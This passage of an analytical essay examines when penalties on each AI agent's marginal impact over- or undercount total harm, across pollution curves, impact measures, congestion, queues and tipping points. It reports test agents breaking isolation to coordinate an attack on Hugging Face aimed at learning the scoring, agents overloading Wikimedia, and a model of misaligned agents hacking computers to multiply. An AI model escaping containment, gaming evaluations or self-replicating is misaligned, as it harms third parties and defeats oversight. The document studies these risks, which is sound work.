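The log-log fit also favours large reductions over small ones. *Blue Skies Bluer?* (Marshall, Apte and colleagues, 2015) makes a similar comparison for deaths from heart and lung disease. With its saturating curve, lowering the concentration by 1 μg/m³ avoids about six deaths per 100,000 people a year if the air starts at 10 μg/m³, and about three if it starts at 25. The estimated number of deaths attributable to US air pollution in 2010 is roughly 80,000 with the near-linear curve and 120,000 with the saturating one. Bringing every place within the federal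 limit of 12 μg/m³ would avoid about 20,400 of these deaths with either curve. That is a quarter of the total with the near-linear curve but only a sixth with the saturating one, because most of the harm then comes from the first few micrograms.

Goodkind and colleagues point out that when a regulator controls only some of the sources, pollution from outside the regulated area can put the large gains at the bottom of the curve out of reach. Each regulator's own effort then seems to achieve little, though their combined efforts might achieve a lot.

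Krewski and colleagues found that the log-log fit predicted survival slightly better, but Marshall and colleagues called the case for the saturating curve not yet conclusive. Later studies have added support at low concentrations. *How low can you go?*, a study of 7.1 million adults, found a saturating curve below 5 μg/m³. *Low-Level PM2.5 Exposure and Mortality in the Medicare Cohort* cites an earlier analysis of older Americans in which the hazard ratio per 10 μg/m³ was 1.07 overall and 1.14 for exposures below 12 μg/m³. But *Long-term exposure to ambient PM2.5 and mortality* found that the shape of the curve depended on whether the analysis compared different people or the same people at different times.

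Whether the harm from air pollution rises linearly with exposure or saturates was still an open question in late 2025. Williams, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Expert perspectives on exposure-response functions for urban health policy*, report curves that are close to linear in US cohorts and saturating in European and Canadian ones. Analysing the cohorts uniformly reduced the differences only slightly. COMEAP (2025), the British government's advisory committee on air pollution and health, updated its view of the curve's shape that October. Citing the committee, Williams and colleagues think there isn't enough evidence to drop the usual assumption of a straight line, though they see value in trying other shapes as a check.

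A newer result concerns exposure over days, not years. The American College of Cardiology's *How Does Exposure to Fine Particulate Matter Air Pollution Impact CV Mortality* (2026) summarizes a meta-analysis of 100 studies of deaths from heart and circulatory disease. The risk rose steeply at low concentrations, flattened between about 75 and 150 μg/m³, and rose steeply again above 150. On such a curve, marginal charges would undercount the harm wherever the slope is below the average harm per microgram, which includes the flat stretch and the early part of the second rise. Epidemiologists with data on millions of people still disagree about the shape of the curve, so an operator with one fleet and a few incidents should probably not be confident about the shape of its own.

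### Impact measures that saturate

Penalties can also undercount harm when the measure of impact stops rising after the first agent, even if each later agent adds as much real harm as the one before.

This is easiest to see in relative reachability, an impact measure that Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018. It asks which states of the world an agent's action has put out of reach. In its simplest form, let R(x; s) be 1 if the agent can get from state x to state s and 0 if it can't. The measured impact is

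$$d = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\bigl(0,\; R(s_{\text{base}};\, s) - R(s_{\text{now}};\, s)\bigr)$$

where S is the set of all states, s_now is the state after the action and s_base is the state that inaction would have led to. If an earlier agent has already made some state s unreachable, both terms for that state are 0 and so is their difference. The second agent starts from the world that the first one left, so it can't lose s again.

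Attainable utility preservation behaves the same way. Suppose the designer uses two auxiliary goals, each worth 10, and the first depends on a customer list staying private. An agent that leaks the list takes that goal from 10 to 0, for a penalty of λ × 10/20, or 0.5λ. A second agent then leaks the list to a different set of outsiders. The first goal is worth 0 and the second is worth 10 whether or not it does this, so the second agent's penalty is zero. If each leak costs the customers 1,000, a hundred leaks cost them 100,000, but the penalty reflects only the first 1,000. If two agents leak the list at the same moment, neither is penalized, because each one's inaction baseline already includes the other's leak.

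Real harm in this example is a straight line, so all of the undercount comes from the measure.

Once the first goal is worth nothing, the denominator that scales the penalty drops from 20 to 10, so any later damage to the other goal counts double. If both goals had depended on privacy, the second agent's penalty would be zero divided by zero.

A more detailed auxiliary goal, whose value depended on how many outsiders held the list, would still lose value after the second leak. Likewise, a description of the world that distinguishes "ten outsiders know" from "twenty outsiders know" gives relative reachability more states whose loss it can penalize. But to choose the right level of detail, designers have to do some of the listing they had hoped to avoid. The designer's own formula can also cause saturation, as in some robot experiments whose joint penalty is logarithmic.

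### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders could count the agents and see what each was doing, which is rare. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the attack in detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking ability and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test would be scored.

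Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, built a mathematical model of the episode from METR's per-agent records, which record when 684 of the 1,206 agents began attacking. (METR's own count is 688.) He divides the agents into three tiers. About a dozen made the discoveries that enabled the attacks, around a hundred reproduced and packaged those discoveries for others, and roughly 700 used the results.

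In Graber's base model, an agent attacks in the hope of finding a general method for getting improperly obtained answers past the scorer. Once one agent finds such a method, all of them can use it. Agents find the method at a rate aA, where A is the number of agents attacking and a is a constant. Each additional attacker makes the discovery likely to come sooner, which makes it more attractive to wait and let others take the risk. Attackers are therefore strategic substitutes over most of the range that matters, meaning that an agent gains less by joining when more agents are already attacking.

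That structure implies a kind of saturation. If A agents attack for a time T, the chance that they find the method is 1 − e^(−aAT). If, for illustration, 684 attackers have a 95 per cent chance, removing one of them lowers it by about 0.02 percentage points, and 684 such reductions add up to only 15 points. If the discovery were the only harm, marginal penalties would cover less than a sixth of it.

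This should not be read as an estimate of one attacker's marginal harm, because substitution in the model concerns the agents' incentive to attack, and the model has no damage function for Hugging Face. An agent that gains little by joining a crowd may still do as much damage as the first attacker, for instance if every intruder leaves behind something that staff have to find and clean up.

The base model also fits the record poorly. Its error in tracking how many agents had joined by each hour was 0.054, against 0.043 for a plain S-shaped curve with no theory behind it. Graber reduced the error to about 0.02 with a version that takes the times of the discoveries as given and lets agents differ in how strongly they believe that the scorer checks their methods. Each discovery lowers how strongly an agent must believe this for attacking to be worthwhile, so another batch of agents joins. This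 version assumes that agents don't influence one another. It therefore implies that removing one ordinary participant wouldn't change how many others joined, but that result follows from the assumption and isn't evidence for it.

METR's findings include evidence for both an undercount and an overcount. One coordinating agent complained of "too many duplicate efforts", which is what we would expect if the agents could substitute for one another. But the agents also reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to inform the rest. Such contributions complement one another, which pushes towards an overcount.

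The agents were also far from interchangeable. Removing a late joiner might have changed very little, whereas removing a discoverer might have kept hundreds of agents out, unless another agent would soon have found the same thing. Graber gives some reason to think another agent might have. Discoveries came at a fairly steady rate of about one per thousand hours of attacking time, and an agent made at least one of them on another agent's instructions, which could perhaps have gone to a different agent. Dividing the harm by 684 would assign the same share to a discoverer and to an agent that joined in the final hours. The per-agent timeline records when each agent ran, used the message board and attacked, but not what damage it did, so it can't be used to calculate D(684) − D(683) for either of them.

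## Congestion and other harm that rises with each added agent

When agents share a server, each one that joins makes the others wait a little longer, so the last to join delays more agents and does more harm than the first. Economists showed this for roads long ago, and their result applies to agents almost unchanged.

Let c(x) be the delay that each of x users suffers. The total delay is D(x) = x·c(x), the average share is c(x), and one more user adds

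$$D'(x) = c(x) + x\,c'(x)$$

The first term is the newcomer's own delay. The second is the delay the newcomer causes the others, because each of the x users now waits c′(x) longer. That second term is also the whole gap between marginal harm and the average share. For whole agents the exact version is

$$D(k) - D(k-1) = c(k) + (k-1)\,[c(k) - c(k-1)]$$

The slowing service fits this formula if the agents, not the staff, do the waiting. In that case c(k) = k/10, so the hundredth agent waits 10 minutes and makes each of the other 99 wait 0.1 minutes longer. The total, 10 + 9.9, is the marginal harm of 19.9 minutes.

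Marginal penalties overcount whenever the harm per agent, here c, rises with the number of users, even if it rises more and more slowly. For example, if c grows as the square root of the number of users x, the total harm grows as x^1.5 and the penalties add up to 1.5 times the harm.

### Charging only for delay to others

A driver on a road with traffic flow x already bears the delay c(x), so a toll only needs to cover the delay the driver adds for others. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) traces this rule to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920 and defines the toll as the marginal cost to society minus the marginal cost to the driver. *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) writes the same toll as x·c′(x), the flow times the slope of the road's delay function, evaluated at the best possible traffic pattern. With that toll in place, drivers who choose routes selfishly produce that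 pattern.

The same applies to an agent whose task reward falls while it waits. A penalty equal to the full marginal harm would count the agent's own delay twice, so the penalty should be x·c′(x) alone. A crawler whose reward ignores time loses no reward from its own delay, so the penalty should include that delay if the crawler's operator cares about it. If the harm falls entirely on outsiders such as staff, the penalty should cover the full marginal harm.

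This complicates any comparison of penalties with harm. With the slowing service, penalties for delay to others sum to 990 minutes, close to the total delay of 1,000, but the agents also bear the 1,000 minutes themselves, so they lose 1,990 in all. With the square-root delay, penalties for delay to others sum to half the harm, while the full marginal harms sum to one and a half times the harm. An auditor therefore has to know what the task reward already includes before calling a set of penalties too large or too small.

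The marginal-cost toll also depends on how much traffic there is. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* illustrates this with a standard network of two parallel roads. One always takes an hour, and the other takes x hours when a flow of x uses it. The marginal-cost toll on the second road equals the total flow, up to a maximum of 1/2. A designer who expects a flow of 1/4 will set a toll of 1/4, which is half the toll needed if the flow turns out to be 1/2 or more. (On this network, a flat toll of 1/2 happens to work at every level of traffic.) An impact penalty learned in a small fleet is likewise too low when used in a large one.

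### Queues

A server that handles requests one at a time forms a queue, and near full load the gap between marginal and average harm becomes very large. In the simplest model, requests arrive at random and independently of one another, and each takes a random (exponentially distributed) time to serve. Let the utilisation ρ be the fraction of the time that the server is busy. The average number of requests in the system, either waiting or in service, is then

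$$D(\rho) = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

If each request does one unit of harm per unit of time it spends in the system, this number is also the harm per unit of time. The average share is D/ρ = 1/(1−ρ) and the slope is 1/(1−ρ)², so marginal harm is 1/(1−ρ) times the average share. The times in the table are multiples of the average service time.

| Utilisation | Requests in the system | A request's own time | Delay it causes others | Marginal harm ÷ average share |
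|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 80% | 4 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 95% | 19 | 20 | 380 | 20 |

On a server that takes a second per request, an agent that calls at 95 per cent load gets its answer after 20 seconds and delays everyone else by more than six minutes in total. The agent cannot tell this from its own wait. Counting only the time spent waiting as harm, and not the service itself, makes the gap slightly worse, because it adds exactly 1 to every ratio in the last column.

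Work also queues up for people who handle AI output. Suppose a volunteer who maintains open-source software can review ten bug reports a week. If AI agents and others send nine a week, a report takes a week on average to get through, and one extra report adds a total of nine weeks of delay to the others. If they sent five a week, an extra report would add about a day and a half in total.

The ratios in the table assume that each agent is a tiny part of the load. Near capacity, they are accurate only if each agent's load is also small compared with the spare capacity. If each agent keeps the server busy 1 per cent of the time, the exact ratio for k agents is 100/(101 − k), which gives 16.7 for 95 agents instead of 20. The 95 marginal penalties then sum to about 317 when the harm is 19, whereas 95 stand-alone penalties would sum to only about 1.

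The formula may overstate congestion in real fleets because it assumes that agents keep sending requests at the same rate however long they wait. Agents that wait for each reply before making the next call slow down as the queue grows, which limits its length. The formula also describes long-run averages, which a short burst of traffic may never reach. It stops applying at ρ = 1, where the queue grows without limit.

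### Harm from pairwise encounters

Harm can also rise because agents collide. In a shared code repository, any two agents may make conflicting edits, and k agents form k(k−1)/2 pairs. If each pair causes an average harm of h, then

$$D(k) = \frac{h\,k(k-1)}{2}, \qquad D(k) - D(k-1) = h(k-1)$$

The average share is h(k−1)/2, so marginal harm is twice the average share for any fleet of two or more. The penalties count each conflict once for each agent in it, as with the pair bonuses in Garrido-Merchán's three-agent team. If every conflict involves m agents, the penalties add up to m times the harm.

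The harm grows with the square of the fleet only if the shared space stays the same size. A hundred agents in one repository form 4,950 pairs, but ten agents in each of ten repositories form 450. An operator who opens a new repository for every ten agents will see conflicts grow in proportion to the fleet and may conclude that the damage elasticity is 1. The marginal penalties still sum to twice the harm, because each is calculated by removing one agent without changing the number of repositories. So an operator who estimates the elasticity by doubling the fleet has to keep the shared space the same size.

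### Traffic accidents

Economists have measured this kind of harm on roads. *The Accident Externality from Driving* (Edlin and Karaca-Mandic, 2005) opens with the example of a crash between a car that runs a red light and one that has a green light. Only one driver is negligent, but the crash would not have happened if either had taken the subway. Each driver's marginal harm is therefore two damaged cars, while the average damage is one car per driver.

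More than 70 per cent of US car accidents involve more than one vehicle. If each of those accidents involved exactly two vehicles, a 1 per cent increase in driving would raise accident costs by about 1.7 per cent. But the figure could be lower, even below 1 per cent, because crowded roads slow cars down and slower crashes may do less damage.

Edlin and Karaca-Mandic modelled the average accident cost per driver as c₁ + c₂T + c₃T². T is traffic density, the miles driven in a state each year divided by its miles of road lane. The first term covers accidents with one vehicle, and the second and third cover accidents that need two and three vehicles in the same place. This average cost corresponds to c(x) in the congestion formula, and the cost to other drivers, c₂T + 2c₃T², corresponds to x·c′(x). Their linear model leaves out the squared term.

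They used insurance costs and premiums for US states from 1987 to 1995. Comparing dense states with sparsely populated ones would probably understate the effect, since states with many accidents have more reason to build safer roads. So they looked at how costs changed within each state as its traffic changed, controlling for national trends and factors such as rainfall, hospital costs and the share of young men. This raised the estimated effect of density from 4.2 to 5.8, in units of a hundredth of a cent. Noise in the mileage figures also pulls the estimate towards zero. Correcting for it with counts of registered vehicles and licensed drivers raised the estimate to 19, so the size of the result depends heavily on this correction.

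In California, a typical extra driver raised other drivers' combined insurance costs by $1,725 to $3,239 a year, depending on the model. The average driver there paid $744 in premiums. Adding the driver's own cost to the cost for others gives a marginal cost of 3.3 or 5.4 times the average, so 1 per cent more driving would raise total costs by an estimated 3.3 or 5.4 per cent. In North Dakota, where traffic is very light, the cost to others was about $10 and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

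Both California ratios exceed the 1.7 that two-car crashes would imply. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic note that US crashes involve nearly three drivers on average, which would make a ratio of about 3 unsurprising. That accounts for the lower estimate but not for the higher one, 5.4, which would require crashes of more than five vehicles if encounters were all that mattered. Dense traffic may also make driving more dangerous in other ways (they mention the strain of concentrating on a crowded highway), or the higher estimate, which has a standard error of about $1,070, may be too high.

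Charging drivers for the accident costs they impose on others would have raised about $220 billion a year nationally if they hadn't driven less in response. Insured accident costs were only about $100 billion, and drivers were already paying those through their premiums. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic defend the excess, arguing that the drivers in a crash should together bear more than its total cost, with the surplus going to a third party such as the government.

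They found no density at which the effect reversed, but an older study of freeways found that accidents per vehicle-mile rose with traffic up to 650 vehicles an hour and then fell. Past that point, marginal charges would undercount accidents, although the same drivers would cause more and more delay.

### What AI traffic costs shared services

Penalties on each agent's marginal impact overcount the harm only if costs rise faster than volume. Published figures on AI crawlers and agents show costs rising with volume, but don't show them rising faster than volume.

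The most detailed figures come from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia. In *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, Petrillo and Müller, two of its product managers, report that its bandwidth use has grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, mostly because of bots. Bots account for 35 per cent of page views but 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic. Human readers tend to want the same popular pages, and Wikimedia keeps copies of those in caching centres around the world. Crawlers request everything, including pages hardly anyone reads, so their requests more often go to a main data centre.

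If the figures are taken at face value, a bot's page view generates about 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as a human's. This is a difference between two kinds of user, but it can easily be mistaken for a cost per request that rises with volume. If bot traffic doubled and human traffic stayed the same, page views would rise by 35 per cent and expensive traffic by 65 per cent. Total cost would then grow faster than volume, even though each bot request would cost as much as before. Marginal charges on the bots would still add up to exactly the cost that the bots impose.

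The volume figures are also unreliable. According to heise online's *Wikipedia: Bot traffic increasingly disguises itself as human*, Wikimedia recorded a jump in apparently human visits in May and June 2025, then updated its bot detection and attributed much of the increase to bots built to look like people. Counting disguised bots as human visitors distorts any curve of cost against bot traffic.

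There is some qualitative evidence of rising harm. In a post that The Signpost (2025) reprinted, the Wikimedia Foundation says it built its systems to absorb sudden surges of human interest, and that steady growth in baseline traffic leaves less room for them. Queues behave this way, since a request delays others more when there is less spare capacity. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) describes many other open-source projects struggling with aggressive AI crawlers. In March 2026, Tweed's *New global API rate limits* (2026) announced that Wikimedia would cap automated requests across its programming interfaces because the load had become unsustainable. None of these sources measures how the harm from one more request changes with the load.

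An outage of the Wikidata Query Service two months later comes closer to showing marginal harm. The service answers questions from Wikimedia's database of facts. Drawing on Wikimedia's incident report, Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that between 7 and 11 May 2026, half of all outside requests timed out at the peak, and six servers gave answers from data more than 20 hours old.

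According to the engineers' own log, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), scrapers overloaded the database, which began rejecting requests, including those from the program that keeps its index up to date. The index fell behind, which triggered a safeguard that slowed requests to the main Wikidata site. A penalty based only on waiting times at the query service would have missed the harm to the main site.

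On Friday the engineers limited the scrapers they could identify, but the outage continued over the weekend. They had sampled only one request in 128, and on Monday they found a scraper that the sample had missed. Once they limited it, timeouts returned to normal. With the other scrapers already limited, this one's marginal harm was nearly all of the remaining excess. A steep part of the curve would explain this, but so would a very large scraper on a straight line, and the log doesn't record how many requests the scraper made.

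In October, Wikimedia disclosed that OpenAI's agents had sent the query service hundreds of thousands of queries, which may have contributed to the outage (Muncaster, 2026, *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*). The incident report attributes the outage to aggressive scrapers and doesn't name OpenAI. Even if the agents did contribute, the number of queries alone wouldn't show how much harm they did, because the harm also depends on how busy the servers were. In the simple queue, a request at 95 per cent load delays others 190 times as much as the same request at half load. Wikimedia hasn't published the load at the time the agents' queries arrived.

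## Thresholds and tipping points

Delay in a queue rises steeply near full load, but without a sudden jump. Other systems work normally until a certain number of agents act, then fail all at once. Let T be that number and H the harm of the failure, so that D(k) = 0 when k is below T and D(k) = H when k is T or more. The marginal harm is H when exactly T agents act and zero otherwise. For the crashing service, T is 50 and H is 1,000 minutes.

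| Agents calling | Total harm | Marginal harm | Sum of penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| 51 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

With 50 callers, any one of them could have prevented the crash by not calling, so each is penalized for all of the harm and the penalties add up to fifty times the actual loss. If a 51st agent calls, the staff still lose 1,000 minutes, but every penalty drops to zero because no single agent could have prevented the crash. The penalties are also zero with 49 callers, when the service stays up, so an operator who sees only the penalties can't tell that harmless fleet from the fleet of 51.

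### From a step to an S-curve

Real services rarely fail at an exact count, because requests differ in size and arrive at uneven intervals. Expected harm then follows an S-curve, which is nearly flat at first, steep around the threshold and nearly flat again afterwards. One convenient formula is

$$D(x) = H\,\frac{x^n}{T^n + x^n}$$

where T is now the number of agents at which half the harm occurs, and n sets the steepness. The damage elasticity, which is the ratio of marginal harm to average share, works out as

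$$\frac{x\,D'(x)}{D(x)} = n\left(1 - \frac{D(x)}{H}\right)$$

So the ratio is n times the fraction of the harm that has not yet occurred. It starts near n, falls to n/2 at the midpoint, and drops below 1 once more than a fraction 1 − 1/n of the harm has occurred. The table uses H = 1,000, T = 50 and n = 10, and treats the number of agents as continuous.

| Agents acting | Total harm | Marginal harm ÷ average share | Sum of penalties |
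|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 40 | 97 | 9.0 | 876 |
| 50 | 500 | 5.0 | 2,500 |
| 60 | 861 | 1.4 | 1,197 |
| 75 | 983 | 0.17 | 168 |
| 100 | 999 | 0.01 | 10 |

The ratio of penalties to harm is highest when the harm is small. The penalties total 10 minutes with either 25 or 100 agents, but the harm rises from one minute to 999. The penalties switch from overcounting to undercounting at about 62 agents, where harm per agent peaks, as the tangent test requires.

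A larger n brings the curve closer to the step, raising the peak overcount and narrowing the range of k over which it occurs. But if extra agents never reduce the harm, one agent's marginal harm can't exceed the total, so the sum of k agents' marginal harms is at most k times the total. The step reaches this limit when exactly T agents act.

### A simulated market that tips

*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured curves of this kind in a simulated financial market. The agents exchange messages over a social network and trade with one another for 30 simulated days. A chosen fraction of the agents are harmful and run a pump-and-dump scheme. They buy up a thinly traded asset, promote it to everyone else, and sell once ordinary traders have bought in. Language models control a few of the agents, and fixed behavioural rules control the rest.

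A run counts as a collapse if, on any single day, the score for the spread of harmful messages reaches 0.55 and either price dislocation reaches 0.21 or liquidity stress (how hard it has become to trade) reaches 0.85. Zhang and colleagues ran each combination of society size and harmful fraction twelve times and looked for the fraction at which half the runs collapsed.

| Agents in the society | Harmful fraction at even odds of collapse | Number of harmful agents | Range from 10% to 90% odds, in percentage points | Marginal harm ÷ average share at even odds |
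|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | 4.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 200 | 3.6% | 7.2 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| 300 | 3.7% | 11.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 500 | 3.4% | 17.2 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 30.0 | – | – |
| 2,000 | 2.2% | 44.0 | – | – |

The last column is a rough calculation from the two columns of percentages. It supposes that a collapse costs a fixed amount and that nothing else does harm, so expected harm is proportional to the odds of collapse. Removing a harmful agent here means replacing it with an ordinary trader. At the tipping point, marginal penalties on the harmful agents would then total somewhere between two and four and a half times the expected harm. (The estimate is coarsest for the smallest society, where two or three agents carry the odds most of the way from 10 to 90 per cent.)

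The larger societies collapsed at a smaller harmful fraction but needed more harmful agents, which makes small tests hard to extrapolate. It took 44 harmful agents to tip a society of 2,000. Extrapolating from the society of 100 would have predicted five if the number stayed constant, or 94 if the fraction did. Over the sizes tested, the number needed grew roughly as the society's size to the power 0.78, so doubling the society raised it by about 70 per cent. Each doubling also reduced the effect of a fixed number of harmful agents by about 40 per cent, measured on the severity score that the fit below uses.

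The severity score is the worst daily level of disruption relative to the cut-offs, and it reaches 1 at collapse. Zhang and colleagues fitted severity as a power of the number of harmful agents and found an exponent of 1.58 overall and 1.68 in conditions where fewer than half the runs collapsed. They call this exponent an elasticity, and if harm is proportional to severity, it is the damage elasticity. Marginal penalties would then add up to about 1.6 or 1.7 times the harm.

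But the exponent is less certain than these figures suggest. Zhang and colleagues reran part of the experiment with only rule-driven agents, under three assumptions about how the market's depth grows with the society. The exponents were between 1.02 and 1.10, and all three confidence intervals included 1, the value at which penalties match harm. The reruns also covered a narrower range, from 3 to 8 harmful agents instead of 1 to 12, so it's unclear whether the change in agents or in range lowered the exponent. So the same simulated market gives a ratio near 1, near 1.6, or above 2, depending on which runs we use and whether we count the disruption or the collapse as the harm.

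The social half of the definition determines when this market tips. When harmful messages could not spread beyond their first recipients, the chance of collapse stayed below one half at every fraction tested. Doubling the average number of connections per agent lowered the tipping point by 1.7 percentage points, but making agents more inclined to follow others barely changed it.

The simulation can't show where a real market of language-model traders would tip, or whether it would. Language models steered at most ten of the 2,000 agents, and when they steered none, the tipping point still fell with society size in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues set the three cut-offs by hand and do not offer them as real-world limits. When all three were raised by 20 per cent, societies of more than 300 agents never reached even odds of collapse at any of the fractions tested. Collapse also depended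 on the type of misconduct. A scheme that faked trading volume never caused one, even with 12 per cent of agents taking part. No agent in the simulation learned from a penalty, so the results don't show how penalised agents would respond.

### Tipping in other agent populations

Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Microphysics* that a catalogue of multi-agent risks can't show whether a given risk appears only above some population size. They argue for controlled experiments that vary the conditions of interaction.

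Several such experiments concern conventions, such as which of two words a population uses for something. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) starts with language-model agents that all agree on one word, then replaces a fraction of them with committed agents that always use the other. It runs each fraction 200 times and looks for the smallest one that flips the whole population in at least half the runs. It also places the committed agents at the best-connected points of the network, at the least-connected points, or at random, to test whether their number is enough to predict the outcome, as a damage function D(k) assumes.

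*Indirect tipping* (2026) compares populations of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents. In one set of experiments, a committed group overturns a consensus on the word "Green" in favour of "Red". In larger populations, the outcome is more predictable and the critical group size is closer to a theoretical value that assumes each agent meets an average of all the others. A flipped convention needn't be harmful, but the pattern suggests that tipping points may become easier to locate as fleets of agents grow. However, *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes simulations with language-model agents as "still unreliable", because the agents behave inconsistently and have their own biases.

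A threshold can also lie in the starting size of a population that recruits. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model misaligned agents that break into computers in order to run more agents. Their equation for the number of agents N is

$$\tau\,\frac{dN}{dt} = N\,[\kappa\,p(N) - \mu]$$

Here τ is the length of one attempt, p(N) is the chance that a joint attempt by N agents succeeds, κ is the number of agents that a success adds per existing agent, and μ is the fraction of agents lost during an attempt. The population grows when p(N) exceeds μ/κ and shrinks otherwise. There can be a critical population size if agents collaborate and p(N) rises with N, but not if they work separately, because then the chance of success doesn't depend on N.

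Suppose κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, so that the population grows only if the chance of success is above 20 per cent. Ten agents with a 10 per cent chance would die out, but a hundred of the same agents with a 30 per cent chance would multiply. When a population is just below the critical size, the marginal harm of one more agent could be all the harm from the takeoff. Crawley and Tanaka conclude that safety tests on a small group can't guarantee the safety of a large one. Their result is purely theoretical and assumes that agents are lost at a constant rate. If defenders notice large groups more easily, the critical size could be higher or might not exist.

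### Averaging over what the others do

An agent usually acts without knowing how many others will do the same, so what it can respond to is its expected marginal harm. Suppose there are N agents in all, and the number of others that act is equally likely to be anything from 0 to N−1. The expected marginal harm is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}\bigl[D(j+1) - D(j)\bigr] = \frac{D(N) - D(0)}{N} = \frac{D(N)}{N}$$

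In this telescoping sum, every value of D between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. The result holds for any curve. All four curves that reach 1,000 units of harm at 100 agents, including the step, give an expected marginal harm of 10. On the crashing service, an agent has a 1 per cent chance of finding exactly 49 others calling, and in that case its call causes the loss of 1,000 minutes.

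The result applies to D(N)/N, the average share when all N agents act, which can differ from an agent's average share when the number of agents acting varies. If an agent always calls the crashing service, and the number of other callers is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, its expected marginal harm is 10 minutes, but its equal share of the harm averages about 7.1 minutes.

The even spread also does a lot of work. If the number of others is equally likely to be anything from a to b−1, the same cancellation gives

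$$\frac{D(b) - D(a)}{b - a}$$

which is the average slope of the curve over that range only. If an agent knows that between 80 and 99 others will call, its expected marginal harm is zero. If it knows that between 40 and 59 will, the figure is 50 minutes, five times the average share at full strength.

When agents decide independently, the number that act can be predicted well without counting them. Suppose each of the other 99 callers calls with probability 0.5. The chance that exactly 49 do is about 8 per cent, so the expected marginal harm is 80 minutes. If each calls with probability 0.8, nearly 80 others call on average, the chance of exactly 49 is about one in a hundred billion, and the expected marginal harm is negligible. The total is even more predictable, relative to fleet size, when the fleet is larger. If 10,000 agents each act with probability 0.5, the number that act will fall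 between 4,900 and 5,100 about 95 per cent of the time.

### Kagan, Budolfson and the chickens

Moral philosophers have long argued over whether people may average in this way. The usual example is a shopper who thinks factory farming is wrong but doubts that buying one chicken affects it. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time 25 are sold. If 67 people buy a chicken one day, the butcher orders two crates, but 66 buyers would have led to the same order, so nobody made a difference. Even the fiftieth customer, whose purchase set off the second order, made no difference, because the next customer would have set it off instead. If exactly 150 people buy a chicken, each of them could have prevented the order of a crate by not buying.

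Harm here rises in a series of small steps, and marginal harm behaves as it does with a single step. Kagan argues that a shopper who doesn't know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens, so the expected effect is one chicken. The expected effect would be the same for any crate size, because a larger crate lowers the chance in proportion to the number of chickens it adds. Kagan admits an exception if a reliable caller tells the shopper that exactly 66 others will buy that day. The shopper could then expect a purchase to harm no chickens, and Kagan accepts that there would be no objection to it based on its consequences.

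Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, thinks the exception is closer to the normal case. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next. By Kagan's reasoning, each buyer would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts to be printed. But given Richard's sales record, the chance of an 18,001st sale is far smaller, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero. Budolfson argues that real supply chains contain buffers like Richard's surplus at every stage, such as unsold meat that goes to dog food. He says these buffers need not be large, as long as people can rely on them being there.

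In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden replies that a buffer moves a threshold without removing it. If orders change less often, they will generally change by more when they do, so the expected effect of a purchase can stay the same. It would fall to almost nothing only if the shopper knew roughly where the thresholds lie and how many others will buy. Budolfson stipulates both facts in his example of Richard, but Hedden doubts that even industry experts know them for chickens.

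*Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) gives the most careful reply, using the telescoping sum. It starts with evidence about large changes in demand. One published estimate implies that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farms would raise only about 760,000 more, because higher demand raises the price and puts off other buyers. If a shopper thinks that any total between 9 and 10 billion chickens this year is equally likely, the expected effect of one purchase is the effect of raising the total from 9 to 10 billion, divided by a billion, however unevenly production responds in between.

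They then drop the assumption of an even spread. Suppose the shopper is 95 per cent sure that the total lies between 9.58 and 9.62 billion, with a bell-shaped distribution. The chance that it falls in any given band one million wide is at most about 4 per cent. If a million extra purchases never add more than two million chickens, the expected effect of one purchase is at least 0.76 − 2 × 0.04, or 0.68 chickens. So averaging still works when the shopper knows a good deal about the total. It fails only when the shopper's uncertainty is small compared with the change in the total needed for production to respond visibly.

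Isaacs and colleagues also think that people who appeal to buffers confuse waste with insensitivity to demand. A shop that always orders a thousand more chickens than it expects to sell wastes a lot of meat, but its orders still rise and fall with its sales. If some information about sales is lost before it reaches the farm, the loss shrinks the effect of a million purchases in the same proportion as the effect of one. Since a million purchases do change production, the loss can't be severe.

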